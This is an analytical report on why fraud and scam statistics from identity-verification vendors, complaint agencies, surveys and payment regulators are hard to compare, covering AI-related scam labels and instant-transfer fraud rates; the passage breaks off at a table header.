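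Firms also report different fraud rates within a single industry. For cryptocurrency businesses, Sumsub gives 2.2% in 2025 and Entrust 5.8% in the year to August 2026, while Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives 22.49% for the first half of 2026. Crypto fraud almost certainly did not grow tenfold in a few months. The three companies have different clients and different criteria for flagging fraud.

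New laws can also change which companies buy identity checks. BetaNews' *One in 25 digital identity checks flagged as fraudulent* reports that the share of checks the verification firm Veriff flagged as fraudulent in the EU and UK rose from 4.29% in 2024 to 9.77% in 2025. Over the same year, Sumsub recorded a 14.6% fall in Europe. Veriff (2025) says that many more European companies now have to buy identity checks, so much of its increase may be "newly measured activity that was previously invisible".

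In small markets, a few clients or a few criminals can determine the national figure. TransUnion gives Nicaragua a suspected fraud rate of 12.5%, the highest of any country it lists, and reports that 65.3% of attempts to create an account there looked fraudulent. Automated sign-ups aimed at one or two websites are a more plausible explanation than fraud by two-thirds of the Nicaraguans who sign up for things online.

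### Growth from almost nothing

Sumsub's figure for the Maldives, a 2,100% rise in deepfakes, could reflect an increase from one case to 22. Sumsub published no counts, so outsiders cannot check this, but other evidence suggests the numbers were very small. According to ScamWatchHQ's unofficial summary of the report, Sumsub included any country with more than 15,000 verification attempts. At the global rate of 2.2%, a country just above that threshold would have about 330 flagged attempts, only some of them deepfakes.

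The percentages themselves hold a clue. If the first year had four cases or fewer, the growth figure, rounded to a whole number, can end only in 00, 25, 33, 50, 67 or 75. Large counts would produce those endings about six times in a hundred. Sumsub's African and Asia-Pacific figures include deepfake growth rates for 11 countries, so chance would give fewer than one such ending. There are five:

| Country | Reported growth | Smallest counts that fit |
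|---|---|---|
| Maldives | 2,100% | 1 to 22 |
| Zambia | 967% | 3 to 32 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 367% | 3 to 14 |
| Malawi | 325% | 4 to 17 |
| Mongolia | 200% | 1 to 3 |

A verification firm also probably does little business in these countries. The figures for Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and South Africa, where it probably does more, don't fit such tiny counts. Larger counts in the same proportions are possible, but five such cases would be an odd coincidence.

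A rise from one to 22 in the Maldives would be too large to blame on chance, but one person reusing a single identity could account for all of it. Veriff has examined identities that it first accepted and then rejected as fraudulent in a later check. Each of the busiest 1% had turned up in at least 38 checks, spread over a dozen businesses or more.

A large rise in one small country can push up the average for a whole continent. Sumsub reports that fraud rose 9.3% in Africa, although it fell 60% in Algeria, 54% in Nigeria, 42% in Kenya and 31% in South Africa. Sumsub probably averaged the countries' percentage changes without weighting them by the number of checks. With that method, Mali's 131% rise and Nigeria's 54% fall would average to a 38.5% rise, even if nearly all the checks were in Nigeria.

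Figures for large regions can also mislead. Entrust received 75 times as many reports of social engineering (manipulating a real person into helping the fraud) as two years earlier, but social engineering's share of all reports rose only twelvefold, from 0.34% to 4.06%. Entrust's total number of reports must therefore have grown about sixfold, so much of the 75-fold rise came from Entrust receiving more reports overall.

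### Better detectors and stricter rules

When a firm improves its software, it finds more fraud even if the amount of fraud hasn't changed. Smile ID, which verifies identities in Africa, flagged nearly 90% of the fraud it blocked in 2025 through signals from the phone rather than image analysis alone, according to Africa Business' *AI Driving Unprecedented Fraud Scale and Sophistication* (2026). A competitor that used only image analysis would have missed much of that fraud and reported a lower rate for the same countries.

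The recorded rate also includes honest people whom the software wrongly flags, as surveys about AI-enabled scams include false alarms. Suppose 2% of attempts are fraudulent and the software catches half of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest applicants. The recorded rate is then about 2.0%, half of it false alarms. If a new version catches 90% of the fraud, the rate rises by 40% to 2.8%, although the amount of fraud hasn't changed. If the old version is used in a country whose identity cards it has rarely processed, and wrongly flags 3% of honest applicants there, that country's recorded rate is 3.9%, although the same 2% of attempts are fraudulent.

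TransUnion's count of "suspected digital fraud" includes some things that are not fraud. It covers any attempt that the client refused in real time, either "due to fraudulent indicators" or "for corporate policy violations", and any that the client later investigated and found to be fraud or "a corporate policy violation". A gambler who opens a second account to collect another welcome bonus could be counted, even though no consumer is harmed.

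Under this definition, a company's suspicion of a country can raise that country's recorded fraud rate. TransUnion acknowledges that businesses apply different risk thresholds to different places. A retailer that distrusts a country will refuse more orders from it, and each refusal counts as a suspected fraud. TransUnion calls its comparisons "directional indicators, not absolute measures of regional safety". Deccan Chronicle's headline, *India’s Digital Fraud Rate Nearly Double Global Average in 2025* (2026), omits this caution.

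Thresholds also make falling rates hard to interpret. TransUnion's global rate was 3.8% in 2025, its lowest since at least 2022. TransUnion suggests that clients may have tuned their systems to let medium-risk transactions through, and that criminals now avoid the systems by approaching consumers directly. If criminals are doing this, scams could rise while the fraud rate falls. Between 2024 and 2025 the rate fell from 13.1% to 7.1% in India, from 10.1% to 4.1% in the Philippines and from 5.0% to 2.8% in Hong Kong. TransUnion credits India's fall to public education and phone-number verification, among other efforts. But the rate fell by between 44% and 59% in three very different places in one year, so a change in TransUnion's clients or their settings is at least as likely an explanation.

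### Which country an attempt belongs to

A gang in Cambodia might use a forged Latvian identity card to open an account with a broker in Cyprus. A firm would record this attempt under Cambodia if it sorts by the device's location, Latvia if it sorts by the document's issuer, and Cyprus if it sorts by the client's base. TransUnion uses the location of the consumer or suspected fraudster during the transaction. Entrust's list of the most-targeted documents, headed by driving licences from Texas, California and Florida, goes by issuer and does not show where the forgers live. Criminals also use software that imitates a phone, which makes device location easy to fake.

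Sumsub's *Global Fraud Index* (2025) ranks 112 countries and assigns fraud to the country targeted. It is hard to use as evidence about why countries differ, because only half of a country's score comes from fraud on Sumsub's platform. The rest comes from access to resources, government intervention and economic health, with weights that Sumsub's staff chose. Any relationship between the index and national income or quality of government would therefore partly reflect how Sumsub built the score. The ranking is also unstable. Crowdfund Insider's *Europe Leading in Fraud Protection, US and Asian Nations See Declines* reports that the United States dropped 36 places in 2025, although Sumsub's fraud rate for North America fell 5.5% that year.

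### Alarm is good for business

Sumsub, Entrust and TransUnion sell protection against the fraud they measure, and they use their reports as marketing. Fintech News Hong Kong's *Sumsub Warns That Identity Fraud Is Becoming Sharper and Better Planned* (2026) is a sponsored post. Three Sumsub executives, Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin (2025), presented the same findings on the World Economic Forum's website.

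The overall fraud rate fell in the latest annual figures from all three firms, which counts against the idea that they simply inflate their numbers. Their commercial interest shows more in what they emphasise. Each stresses that the remaining fraud is more sophisticated, which may be true, but each decides for itself what counts as sophisticated. Entrust (2026) announced that sophisticated document fraud had "surged 20x", while its overall rate of document fraud fell from 3.1% to 2.5%. Forgeries that Entrust classes as "hard" make up 1.0% of document fraud in Europe and under 0.4% in the Americas and Asia Pacific.

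The 180% increase in high-quality attacks that Sumsub reports is the rise in their share of all fraud, from 10% to 28%. Because fraud as a whole became rarer, such attacks rose from 0.26% of checks to 0.62%, an increase of about 137%. That is still large, if the definition of a high-quality attack stayed the same.

Errors also arise when other outlets repeat the firms' figures. Sumsub reported falls of 14.6% in Europe and 5.5% in North America, and a rise of 9.3% in Africa. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI and Deepfake-Powered Fraud Skyrockets Amid Identity Fraud Stagnation* swaps the figures for Europe and North America, and ScamWatchHQ reports a 5.5% fall in Africa.

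### Two vendors, the same country, the same year

Sumsub and TransUnion both published 2025 figures for Kenya, South Africa and the United States. Sumsub reports that the United States has the highest rate in North America, so its rate for Canada can be no higher than 1.4%. The last column shows the share of adults who said they fell victim to digital fraud between August and December 2025. It comes from TransUnion's online survey of 12,730 adults in 18 countries and territories.

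| | Sumsub rate | TransUnion rate | Fell victim, TransUnion survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 2.3% | 2.3% | 12% |
| South Africa | 1.4% | 3.0% | 12% |
| United States | 1.4% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Canada | 1.4% or less | 4.4% | 6% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because Sumsub's come from identity checks and TransUnion's from transactions of all kinds, but newspapers print both as a country's "fraud rate". The two firms rank these four countries in opposite orders, with Kenya worst for Sumsub and best for TransUnion. Microblink's *Fraud Report 2026* lists Canada and the United States as having the highest rates of fakes among the identity documents the firm scans.

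TransUnion's rates of suspected fraud don't match its own survey either. Of the 18 places surveyed, Zambia had the lowest rate, 1.1%, but tied for the highest share of respondents who reported being victims, 14%. Across the 18, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.25, too weak to distinguish from no relationship. The survey has the usual faults of online panels, but it at least asked people whether someone had defrauded them.

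Sumsub and TransUnion agree somewhat more on how fraud changed over time than on its level. In Hong Kong, Sumsub recorded a fall of 43%, according to ScamWatchHQ, and TransUnion recorded a fall of 44%. Both firms also recorded a fall in India, though TransUnion's was twice as large. But in the Philippines, TransUnion's rate fell by more than half, while Sumsub described the level of fraud as stable.

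### What the logs are good for

Verification firms can see attacks that no victim or police officer would notice. In an injection attack, a criminal feeds a prepared image or video straight into the verification software in place of the camera's picture. Smile ID detected more than 100,000 such attempts a month in 2025. Sumsub found its first documents forged with general-purpose AI tools that year. Even a handful of cases is useful, since banks elsewhere can learn what to look for from a single method that succeeds in the Maldives. Firms can also publish their data quickly. In November 2026, Entrust published data up to August of that year.

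These firms' records can also show trends if the customer base stays the same. Sumsub's gambling data come closer to meeting that condition than its national rates because they cover one industry. They show fraud in Africa falling in 2025 and rebounding in early 2026, although a few new betting companies among Sumsub's clients could produce the same pattern. A firm could rule that out by publishing rates for only the businesses that were clients in both years, with the number of attempts beside each percentage. It could also run its newest detector on the previous year's images to separate new fraud from fraud that the old software had missed.

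## What victims report to police and consumer agencies

Complaints to police and consumer agencies record the money people say they lost, so they measure harm much more directly than the logs of verification firms, which record attacks on businesses, most of them unsuccessful. But victims file complaints only if they recognise the scam, know where to report it and think it worth the trouble. The national total also depends on which organisations share their records with the body that compiles it.

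### Who may report, and what counts

The United States has two national totals of reported losses. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, takes reports of internet crime from people and businesses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts their losses at $20.9 billion, including losses from data breaches and ransomware as well as scams. Businesses lost $3 billion of that to business email compromise, in which criminals hack or imitate an email account to redirect a payment. Complainants outside the United States lost almost $1.6 billion of the total.

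The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counts fraud against consumers, both online and offline. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress, gives 3 million reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. The FTC's database also includes reports from nearly 180 other sources, including IC3, so adding the FTC and IC3 totals would count many losses twice. The FTC's *Sentinel Data Book* states that its reports are unverified, whereas FBI analysts review some complaints and adjust the losses.

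Neither total includes most of what victims tell their banks. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of American adults, notes that reports to banks and payment apps usually don't reach the national systems that police use. Zelle only gives victims a link to the FTC's reporting form. Western Union, MoneyGram and Microsoft send reports directly, but they sent 60,000 in 2025, about 2% of the FTC's total.

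The American figures also grow when more sources contribute reports. The FTC attributes the rise in reported losses since 2020 largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. But it added 70 data sources in 2025 alone, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), which probably explains some of the latest increase. *Consumer Protection* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found at least 13 federal agencies working on scams largely independently. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *GAO reports continuing lack of agency coordination to combat fraud* (2026), the government still can't determine how many scam complaints it receives.

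India's home ministry takes fraud complaints through a national cybercrime portal and a telephone helpline, 1930, which alerts banks so that they can try to freeze the money. South African victims go to a police station or their bank, and the banks' risk centre, SABRIC, publishes yearly figures on digital banking fraud. India's total therefore covers people who reported to the state, while SABRIC's covers bank customers and would miss someone who lost money from a cryptocurrency wallet.

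The FBI's figures cannot replace data from national systems like these, because they mainly reflect who has reason to complain to an American agency. In 2025 IC3 received 7,479 complaints from Canada, 5,879 from India, 1,532 from South Africa and 1,219 from Nigeria. That is about 18 per 100,000 people in Canada, 2.4 in South Africa and 0.5 or less in Nigeria and India. Kenya, which had the highest share of victims in GASA's 2025 survey, is not among the 20 foreign countries with the most complaints.

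Complaint rates vary widely even among people who report to the same agency on the same form. IC3 received 434 complaints per 100,000 residents in Alaska and 168 in Iowa. Among the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, New Jersey ranked 42nd for complaints per head but sixth for losses per head, while Alaska ranked second for complaints and 19th for losses.

### Australia's merged total

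Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, part of the consumer regulator, merges records from five organisations, including an exchange through which banks share fraud data. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

| Source | Reports | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Scamwatch, the Centre's public reporting site | 200,675 | A$334.8m |
| ReportCyber, the police portal for cybercrime | 58,876 | A$774.2m |
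| Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, the banks' exchange | 202,943 | A$842.3m |
| IDCARE, a charity that supports victims | 47,589 | A$535.8m |
| ASIC, the financial regulator | 1,565 | A$135.0m |
| Duplicates removed | −30,125 | −A$438.1m |
| **Total** | **481,523** | **A$2.18bn** |

Australia's total would have been less than a sixth as large if it had published only the figures from Scamwatch, its public reporting site. About 98% of the banks' records involve a loss, compared with 14% of Scamwatch reports. Many Scamwatch reports come from people who spotted the scam in time and wanted to warn others.

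The merged total is still approximate. The Centre finds duplicates between Scamwatch and ReportCyber by matching names and amounts, but the banks' records arrive without names, and the Centre says some overlap between them and ReportCyber is likely. The banks' figures also include money that customers later got back. The previous edition understated the number of bank records with a loss by about 27,000 because the data exceeded a spreadsheet's row limit.

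Reported losses were A$1.8 billion in 2021, A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.7 billion in 2023, A$2.0 billion in 2024 and A$2.2 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is 7.8% above 2024 but 29.7% below the 2022 peak. The banks' exchange has stopped disclosing which banks contribute, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a change in reported losses comes from banks joining or leaving. Membership changes are unlikely to explain the whole fall since 2022, which is larger than the total the exchange contributed in 2025.

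The 7.8% rise is less certain. The total grew by about A$157 million, and A$42 million of that came through ASIC, which had introduced a simpler online form and received a batch of reports from overseas victims of a single case. The whole increase was in "other" scams, where losses rose by A$290 million while losses to the five costliest types of scam fell by A$133 million. More than half of the banks' losses are in the "other" category, so a change in how banks label or share their records could produce this pattern as easily as a new wave of fraud.

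A household survey by the Australian Bureau of Statistics found that 2.7% of Australians, or 596,600 people, experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 fewer than the year before. Meanwhile, the number of official reports with a loss rose by 11.2%, which suggests that Australia is recording a larger share of its scams. However, the survey and the reports don't cover exactly the same period, and most of the drop in the survey was in phishing.

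Within Australia, some groups report less than others. People who told Scamwatch that they speak a language other than English made 5% of its reports, though more than a fifth of Australians speak one at home. The language question is optional, so their true share is higher, but probably still below a fifth. Their median reported loss was A$750, compared with A$400 overall.

### How much Americans leave unreported

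Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. It recruits its panel mainly by phoning random numbers, so its sample should represent the public better than the volunteer panels that GASA uses. Gallup defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, and counted identity theft and false card charges only if someone had tricked the victim personally.

Six percent of adults, about 15 million people, had lost money to a scam in 2025. Gallup estimated the total by multiplying the unrounded share by the adult population and the average loss:

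**5.8% × 267.2 million adults × $4,371 = about $68 billion**

Gallup's estimate is more than four times the losses reported to the FTC. Its 95% range runs from $33 billion to $114 billion, and even the low end is twice the FTC's figure. The range is wide because a few people lost tens of thousands of dollars, while the median loss, counting scams on anyone in the household, was $500. The total leaves out repeat losses because Gallup asked only about each household's costliest scam. The survey's funders include banks, Meta and AT&T, which have an interest in who gets blamed for scams.

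Gallup's total is similar to GASA's $64.8 billion for the United States in 2025, but the match is closer to a coincidence than a confirmation, because Gallup estimates about a quarter as many victims and four times the average loss.

In Gallup's survey, American victims had reported 79% of scams to at least one organisation, most often a bank (55%) or payment app (25%). They had reported 18% to state or local police, 10% to the FTC and 7% to federal police. The FTC, federal police or both received reports of 13%. In the Australian survey, 71% of people who experienced a scam notified an authority or heard about it from one. Victims in the two countries may be about equally willing to report scams, but only Australia's national total includes reports to banks.

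Victims report large losses more often. They reported 3% of scams that cost less than $125 to the FTC or federal police, 11% of those that cost between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Official reports can therefore cover 13% of scams but nearly a quarter of the money lost. Among victims who reported to nobody, 75% thought reporting wouldn't help them get their money back and 58% were unsure where to report. Houtti and colleagues found that people in poorer countries more often didn't know how to report, so the gap between harm and complaints is probably wider there.

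The FTC's own estimates of unreported losses are much less precise. It put consumers' total fraud losses in 2024 at up to $195.9 billion. For people aged 60 and over, ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* gives a range of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method. Gallup's upper limit for 2025 is $114 billion, so the FTC's highest figure for all ages looks too high, unless losses fell sharply that year even as reported losses rose.

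### Equal losses, unequal totals

Suppose two countries of the same size each lose $1 billion a year to scams. Victims report 30% of the money they lose in Country C and 3% in Country D. The last column gives the figures if Country D instead loses $3 billion.

| | Country C (invented) | Country D (invented) | Country D, with triple the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True losses | $1 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
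| Share reported | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| **Official total** | **$300 million** | **$30 million** | **$90 million** |

If Countries C and D lose the same amount to fraud, Country C's official total is ten times Country D's. If Country D loses three times as much as Country C, Country C's official total is still more than three times as large, so the official ranking reverses the true one, as it did with Countries A and B. Country D would have to lose more than $10 billion for its official total to exceed Country C's.

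Trends can mislead in the same way. If Country D opens a helpline and the share of losses reported rises from 3% to 9%, while true losses fall by a quarter to $750 million, the official total more than doubles, from $30 million to $67.5 million. A law requiring banks to refund victims, like the UK's, could have a similar effect by giving victims a reason to report.

Researchers can correct an official total by dividing it by the share reported. Countries with low reporting need the largest corrections, but their shares also have to be measured most accurately, because a small error changes the result more. Country D's $30 million represents $1.5 billion if the share is really 2%, but $750 million if it is 4%. In Country C, an error of one percentage point changes the estimate by only about 3%.

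Official totals may distort the comparison between the United States and Australia. Figures from the FTC and Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre put 2025 losses at about US$50 per head in each country. But Gallup's estimate for the United States is about $200 per head, with a lower limit of nearly $100. Australia's true losses would have to be about twice its official total to match that lower limit. This is possible, because not every bank has to contribute data and some victims of large romance scams don't report them. But the Centre thinks many people who don't report lost little or nothing, so Americans probably lose more per head than Australians.

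### How AI gets into the record

IC3 labels any complaint that mentions AI as "AI Related." In 2025, the label applied to 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893.3 million in losses (4.3%). Investment scams account for $632.0 million of those losses. The scams that get the most press coverage account for far less. Business email compromise with a reference to AI cost $30.3 million, and the FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice can stand in for a relative, at just over $5 million.

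The label is accurate only if victims notice AI and mention it only when the scammer used it. The BBB Institute's keyword search showed that both conditions can fail. Some investment scams probably inflate the FBI's figure. The FTC has sued companies for falsely claiming that their AI products would make customers money, and someone who lost savings to a fake "AI trading" scheme would probably mention AI in a complaint even if the scammer used none.

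The FBI's breakdown of AI complaints by type of crime is also incomplete. Its categories add up to 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints, leaving out about 40% of them and about $95 million of the losses. IC3 did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so the figures cannot yet show whether AI-related losses are rising.

The FBI argues that many victims don't realise AI was involved, because investment complaints that mention AI account for only $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams. But that gap would also appear if most scammers didn't use AI. Gressel and colleagues found better evidence in the daily use of ChatGPT by romance-baiting operations. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion in 2025 to cryptocurrency investment scams, which the FBI attributes largely to the same kind of operation. If most of these groups now write with AI, AI-involved losses in IC3's records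 could be several times the published figure.

Gallup asked every victim whether the scam included AI or a deepfake, and 12% said yes. That is more than five times the AI share of complaints to the FBI. The gap is partly because a direct question prompts people who would not have mentioned AI themselves, and partly because IC3 also takes complaints about crimes such as harassment and data breaches. The 12% depends on victims' own judgement, a weakness it shares with other survey answers about AI. It also comes from 472 households, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 16%. If scams with AI cost as much on average as the others, they would account for about $8 billion of the $68 billion total, but Gallup published no average loss for them.

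The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, gives a third figure. Its *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. The group starts from a US Bureau of Justice Statistics finding, described in a Consumer Federation of America (2026) press release, that 14% of financial fraud victims reported to the authorities. Dividing one by 0.14 gives about 7.1, the multiplier in the 2025 update of the group's *The Scam Economy*. Multiplying the FBI's total of $20.9 billion by 7.1 gives $148.2 billion, and multiplying its $893 million for AI-related fraud gives $6.3 billion. The press release says that AI fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the $148.2 billion already includes that amount because the FBI's total includes the $893 million.

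The main flaw in this method is that it divides the money reported lost by the share of victims who report. Take 100 scams, of which 90 cost $100 each and 10 cost $10,000 each, for a total of $109,000. If victims report 3% of the small ones and 20% of the large ones, roughly as Gallup found, they report 4.7% of the scams but $20,270 of the money. Dividing $20,270 by 4.7% gives about $431,000, around four times the true loss. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), the original report, calls its estimate for 2024 conservative. But the $148.2 billion estimate for 2025 is above the top of Gallup's range, and removing business email compromise and foreign complainants would lower it only to about $115 billion.

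The $6.3 billion also assumes that victims of AI-enabled scams are as likely to report as other victims, and that the FBI's label covers every complaint that involved AI. With the ratio of Gallup's total to the FTC's, about 4.3, the same $893 million would become $3.8 billion. The multiplier is probably too high, but the result could still be too low because the multiplier corrects only for victims who didn't report, not for those who reported without noticing the AI.

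The FTC's statement to Congress breaks fraud down by type, payment method and means of contact, but gives no figure for losses involving AI. Australia's main tables sort losses by type of scam and have no category for AI. The FBI does have a label for AI, so a ranking of countries by officially recorded AI losses would put the United States above Australia simply because of this difference in record-keeping.

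## What payment records show about instant transfers

Banks record both how much money their customers send and how much fraudsters take, so their records, unlike complaint totals, can be used to calculate a fraud rate. Regulators in Europe, Britain and Brazil collect these records from most of the banking system, which makes the records the best evidence on the common claim that instant transfers cause more fraud. They cover only fraud that banks spotted or victims reported to them, and the published totals do not separate out scams that used AI.

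### How an instant transfer settles

An instant-payment system moves money between accounts within seconds, at any hour. Aurazo, Banka and colleagues (2026), in *Global practices in pricing fast payments*, count more than 120 jurisdictions that have such a system or plan one. Brazil's system, Pix, carried 5.9 billion payments a month in 2025. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, built a simulator of Pix from central bank data and describe how a payment works:

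1. The payer chooses a recipient by scanning a QR code, typing the account details or entering a "key" that stands for the account.
2. The payer's bank looks up the key in a central directory. The directory returns the age of the receiving account, the number of payments it has recently received and any fraud warnings from other banks.
3. The bank sends the payment, refuses it or holds it for review. It can hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night.
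4. The payer's bank takes the money from the payer's account, the recipient's bank adds it to the recipient's, and the two banks settle through the central bank. This step takes seconds.
5. The payer's bank can no longer reverse the payment. If the customer reports a scam, the bank can only ask the recipient's bank to freeze whatever is left.

Scammers move stolen money through mule accounts so that little is left to recover. In a case from the Brazilian central bank's training material, five victims paid into four mule accounts. Within two to four minutes, the mules forwarded the money to a single hub account, and from there it went to about twenty more. In under five hours, R$863,000 (roughly $150,000) had passed through four layers of accounts.

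Victims can rarely act that fast. Zeimarani and colleagues used official complaint statistics to model how long victims take to report. In their model, about a third of victims have a median delay of 20 minutes, and the rest have a median delay of five days. The banks then need one to three minutes to notify each other. Even a typical victim in the faster group therefore reports after the first mule has emptied the account. In 2025, Brazil's official return mechanism recovered only 9% of the money in the fraud reports that banks accepted.

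### How cards and slower transfers differ

A shop learns within seconds that a card payment has been approved, but the money usually reaches the shop's bank a day or more later. The cardholder can dispute the payment for weeks or months, and the cardholder's bank can then reclaim the money from the shop's bank through a chargeback. A scammer who wants to take card payments also needs a merchant account, and the firm that provides it may have to cover the chargebacks, so it has a reason to check who its merchants are.

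An ordinary bank transfer falls between the two. In the euro area it normally arrives by the next working day, so a bank that hears about a scam within hours may still be able to stop the payment. Once the money has arrived, the sender has no automatic right to get it back, just as with an instant transfer. The main protection an ordinary transfer adds is therefore a delay of up to a day or so. The delay helps people who quickly realise that the caller wasn't from their bank, but not people who spend months paying into a fake investment.

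Whether the bank or the customer bears the loss depends more on who made the payment than on how fast it was. European law generally requires banks to refund unauthorised payments unless the customer was grossly negligent, but it has given much weaker protection to victims who were tricked into paying. In most card fraud, criminals make the payment themselves with stolen details, whereas most transfer fraud relies on persuading the victim to pay. Victims of card fraud are therefore more likely to get a refund.

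### The common European figures

Banks in the European Union, Iceland and Norway report fraud every six months under common rules. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts total payment fraud at €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023. That was about €2 in every €100,000 paid.

Bank transfers (the report calls them credit transfers) accounted for €2.5 billion of the fraud and cards for €1.3 billion. But fraud made up a larger share of the value of card payments, 0.033% against 0.001% for transfers, because transfers include the very large sums that companies pay each other.

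In 2024 fraudsters manipulated the payer in about 74% of transfer fraud by value, up from 65% in 2023. These percentages imply that such fraud grew by about €540 million, slightly more than total transfer fraud did. Other transfer fraud, such as payments criminals made with stolen passwords, fell slightly.

The €2.5 billion is the value of the fraudulent transfers. Losses from transfer fraud were €2.2 billion, and customers bore about 85% of them, or nearly €1.9 billion, compared with 38% of losses from card fraud. The difference between the value of the transfers and the losses suggests that banks recovered some of the money, but it doesn't measure how much, because banks may record a loss in a later period than the fraud. For cards, recorded losses (€1.33 billion) were even higher than the value of the fraud (€1.29 billion).

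The EBA and ECB also report that losses across all payment types grew by 23% while fraud grew by 17%, and suggest that banks became less effective at recovering stolen money. That explanation doesn't fit bank transfers, where losses grew by 16% and fraud by 24%.

The figures vary widely between countries, and the ranking depends on the measure. The table covers bank transfers in 2024, and its fourth column shows the value of fraud per person.

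| | Fraud as share of value | Fraud as share of number | Fraud per resident | Customers' share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 0.006% | 0.002% | €10 | 100% |
| Malta | 0.003% | 0.009% | €6 | 72% |
| Belgium | 0.002% | 0.004% | €18 | 92% |
| Sweden | 0.002% | 0.001% | €11 | 93% |
| Romania | 0.002% | 0.003% | €3 | 97% |
| Austria | 0.001% | 0.004% | €7 | 59% |
| Germany | 0.001% | 0.002% | €6 | 89% |
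| France | 0.001% | 0.002% | €5 | 88% |
| Poland | 0.001% | 0.002% | €4 | 98% |
| Netherlands | below 0.0005% | 0.002% | €8 | 89% |

Slovenia has the highest fraud rate by value of any country in the report, followed by Lithuania. Lithuania has the highest rate by number, followed by Malta, but Lithuanian banks overreported. Belgium loses far more per resident than Slovenia, and far more than Lithuania if Lithuania's overstated total is scaled down. The Netherlands has the lowest rate by value but more fraud per resident than Germany or France, probably because large business payments pass through Dutch banks and dilute the rate. Banks in Italy and Hungary also misreported some of their figures.

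Payment records can also contradict surveys. GASA's 2026 estimates implied that Spaniards lose about twice as much per adult to scams as the French. Payment records for 2024 show about twice as much fraud of all kinds per resident in France (€13.30) as in Spain (€6.50). GASA's Spanish total, €6.65 billion, is about 21 times the €318 million that banks in Spain recorded. The two sources cover different years, and the bank figures include stolen cards and fraud against businesses. But a gap that large means Spanish banks record only a small part of what people call scams, GASA's survey greatly overstates losses, or both.

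### Instant and ordinary transfers compared

The European report has data on instant transfers from most EU countries but publishes no fraud rate for them. It shows that instant transfers grew from just under 10% of all transfers by number in the first half of 2022 to nearly 16% in the second half of 2024, but only from about 2% to 4% by value. The average fraudulent instant transfer in late 2024 was €1,332, compared with €3,012 for an ordinary one.

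Over that period, the fraud rate for instant transfers fell by about 9% by value but rose by about 39% by number. The total value of instant transfers grew by 74% and the value of fraud by 59%, while the number of transfers grew by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%. The average amount stolen per fraudulent transfer fell from €2,299 to €1,332.

France does publish separate rates. OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), from the French body that monitors the security of payments, gives these figures for fraud as a share of value:

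| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant transfers | 0.0465% | 0.0408% |
| Ordinary euro transfers | 0.0019% | 0.0020% |
| All transfers | 0.0011% | 0.0015% |

In 2025, the share of money lost to fraud was about 20 times as high for instant transfers as for ordinary transfers. It was still lower for instant transfers than for card payments, where it was 0.049%.

The twentyfold gap could exist even if speed added no risk, because consumers make most instant transfers, while ordinary transfers include salaries, taxes and payments between companies. Suppose that consumers' payments have a fraud rate of 0.04% at either speed, that business payments have a rate of 0.001%, and that consumers' payments make up 2.5% of the value of ordinary transfers. The rate for ordinary transfers would then be 0.002%, as in France. Measuring the effect of speed would require comparing similar payments by similar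 people, and the French report doesn't break down its figures that way.

Fraudsters also steal money through slower transfers. Growth figures in the French report imply that instant transfers accounted for about €207 million of the €485 million stolen through transfers in 2025, so more than half of the money was stolen through slower ones.

### Counting payments, cases or money

In Britain, people often combine two official figures to calculate a fraud rate for Faster Payments, the country's instant-payment system. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body, gives 417,460 for authorised payment fraud in 2023. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2024) reports that Faster Payments carried 4.5 billion payments worth £3.7 trillion that year. Dividing 417,460 by 4.5 billion gives about 0.009%.

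The 417,460 figure is the number of fraudulent payments, though it is sometimes taken for the number of scams. UK Finance counted 232,427 cases, some with several payments each, and using cases instead gives a rate of about 0.005%. The difference matters because some scams involve many more payments than others. In 2025, romance scams averaged 9.7 payments per case, while purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, averaged about 1.5. By value, the 2023 rate is 0.012%, or £459.7 million out of £3.7 trillion.

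The calculation is also slightly off because UK Finance's figures include other kinds of transfer, such as international payments, while the 4.5 billion covers only Faster Payments. The regulator found that 98% of fraudulent authorised payments in 2022 went through Faster Payments, according to Electronic Payments International, so correcting for this barely changes the rate by number of payments. The rate by value could change more, since international payments may be larger.

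The regulator also said that scams were "less than 0.1%" of Faster Payments in 2022, but this was only an upper limit and doesn't show that the rate fell by nine-tenths within a year. UK Finance counted 372,266 fraudulent payments in 2022, which would be 0.1% of the total only if Faster Payments had carried about 372 million payments that year. It carried more than that in January 2025 alone, according to *Payment Statistics January 2026* (2026). The rate in 2021, when there were 345,137 fraudulent payments, can't have been 0.1% either, for the same reason.

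A simple formula connects the two kinds of rate:

**rate by value = rate by number × (average fraudulent payment ÷ average payment)**

The table applies it to the payment types that have suitable figures. The Pix figures are for 2025, the British ones for 2023 and the European ones for 2024.

| | Average fraudulent payment | Average payment | Rate by number | Rate by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
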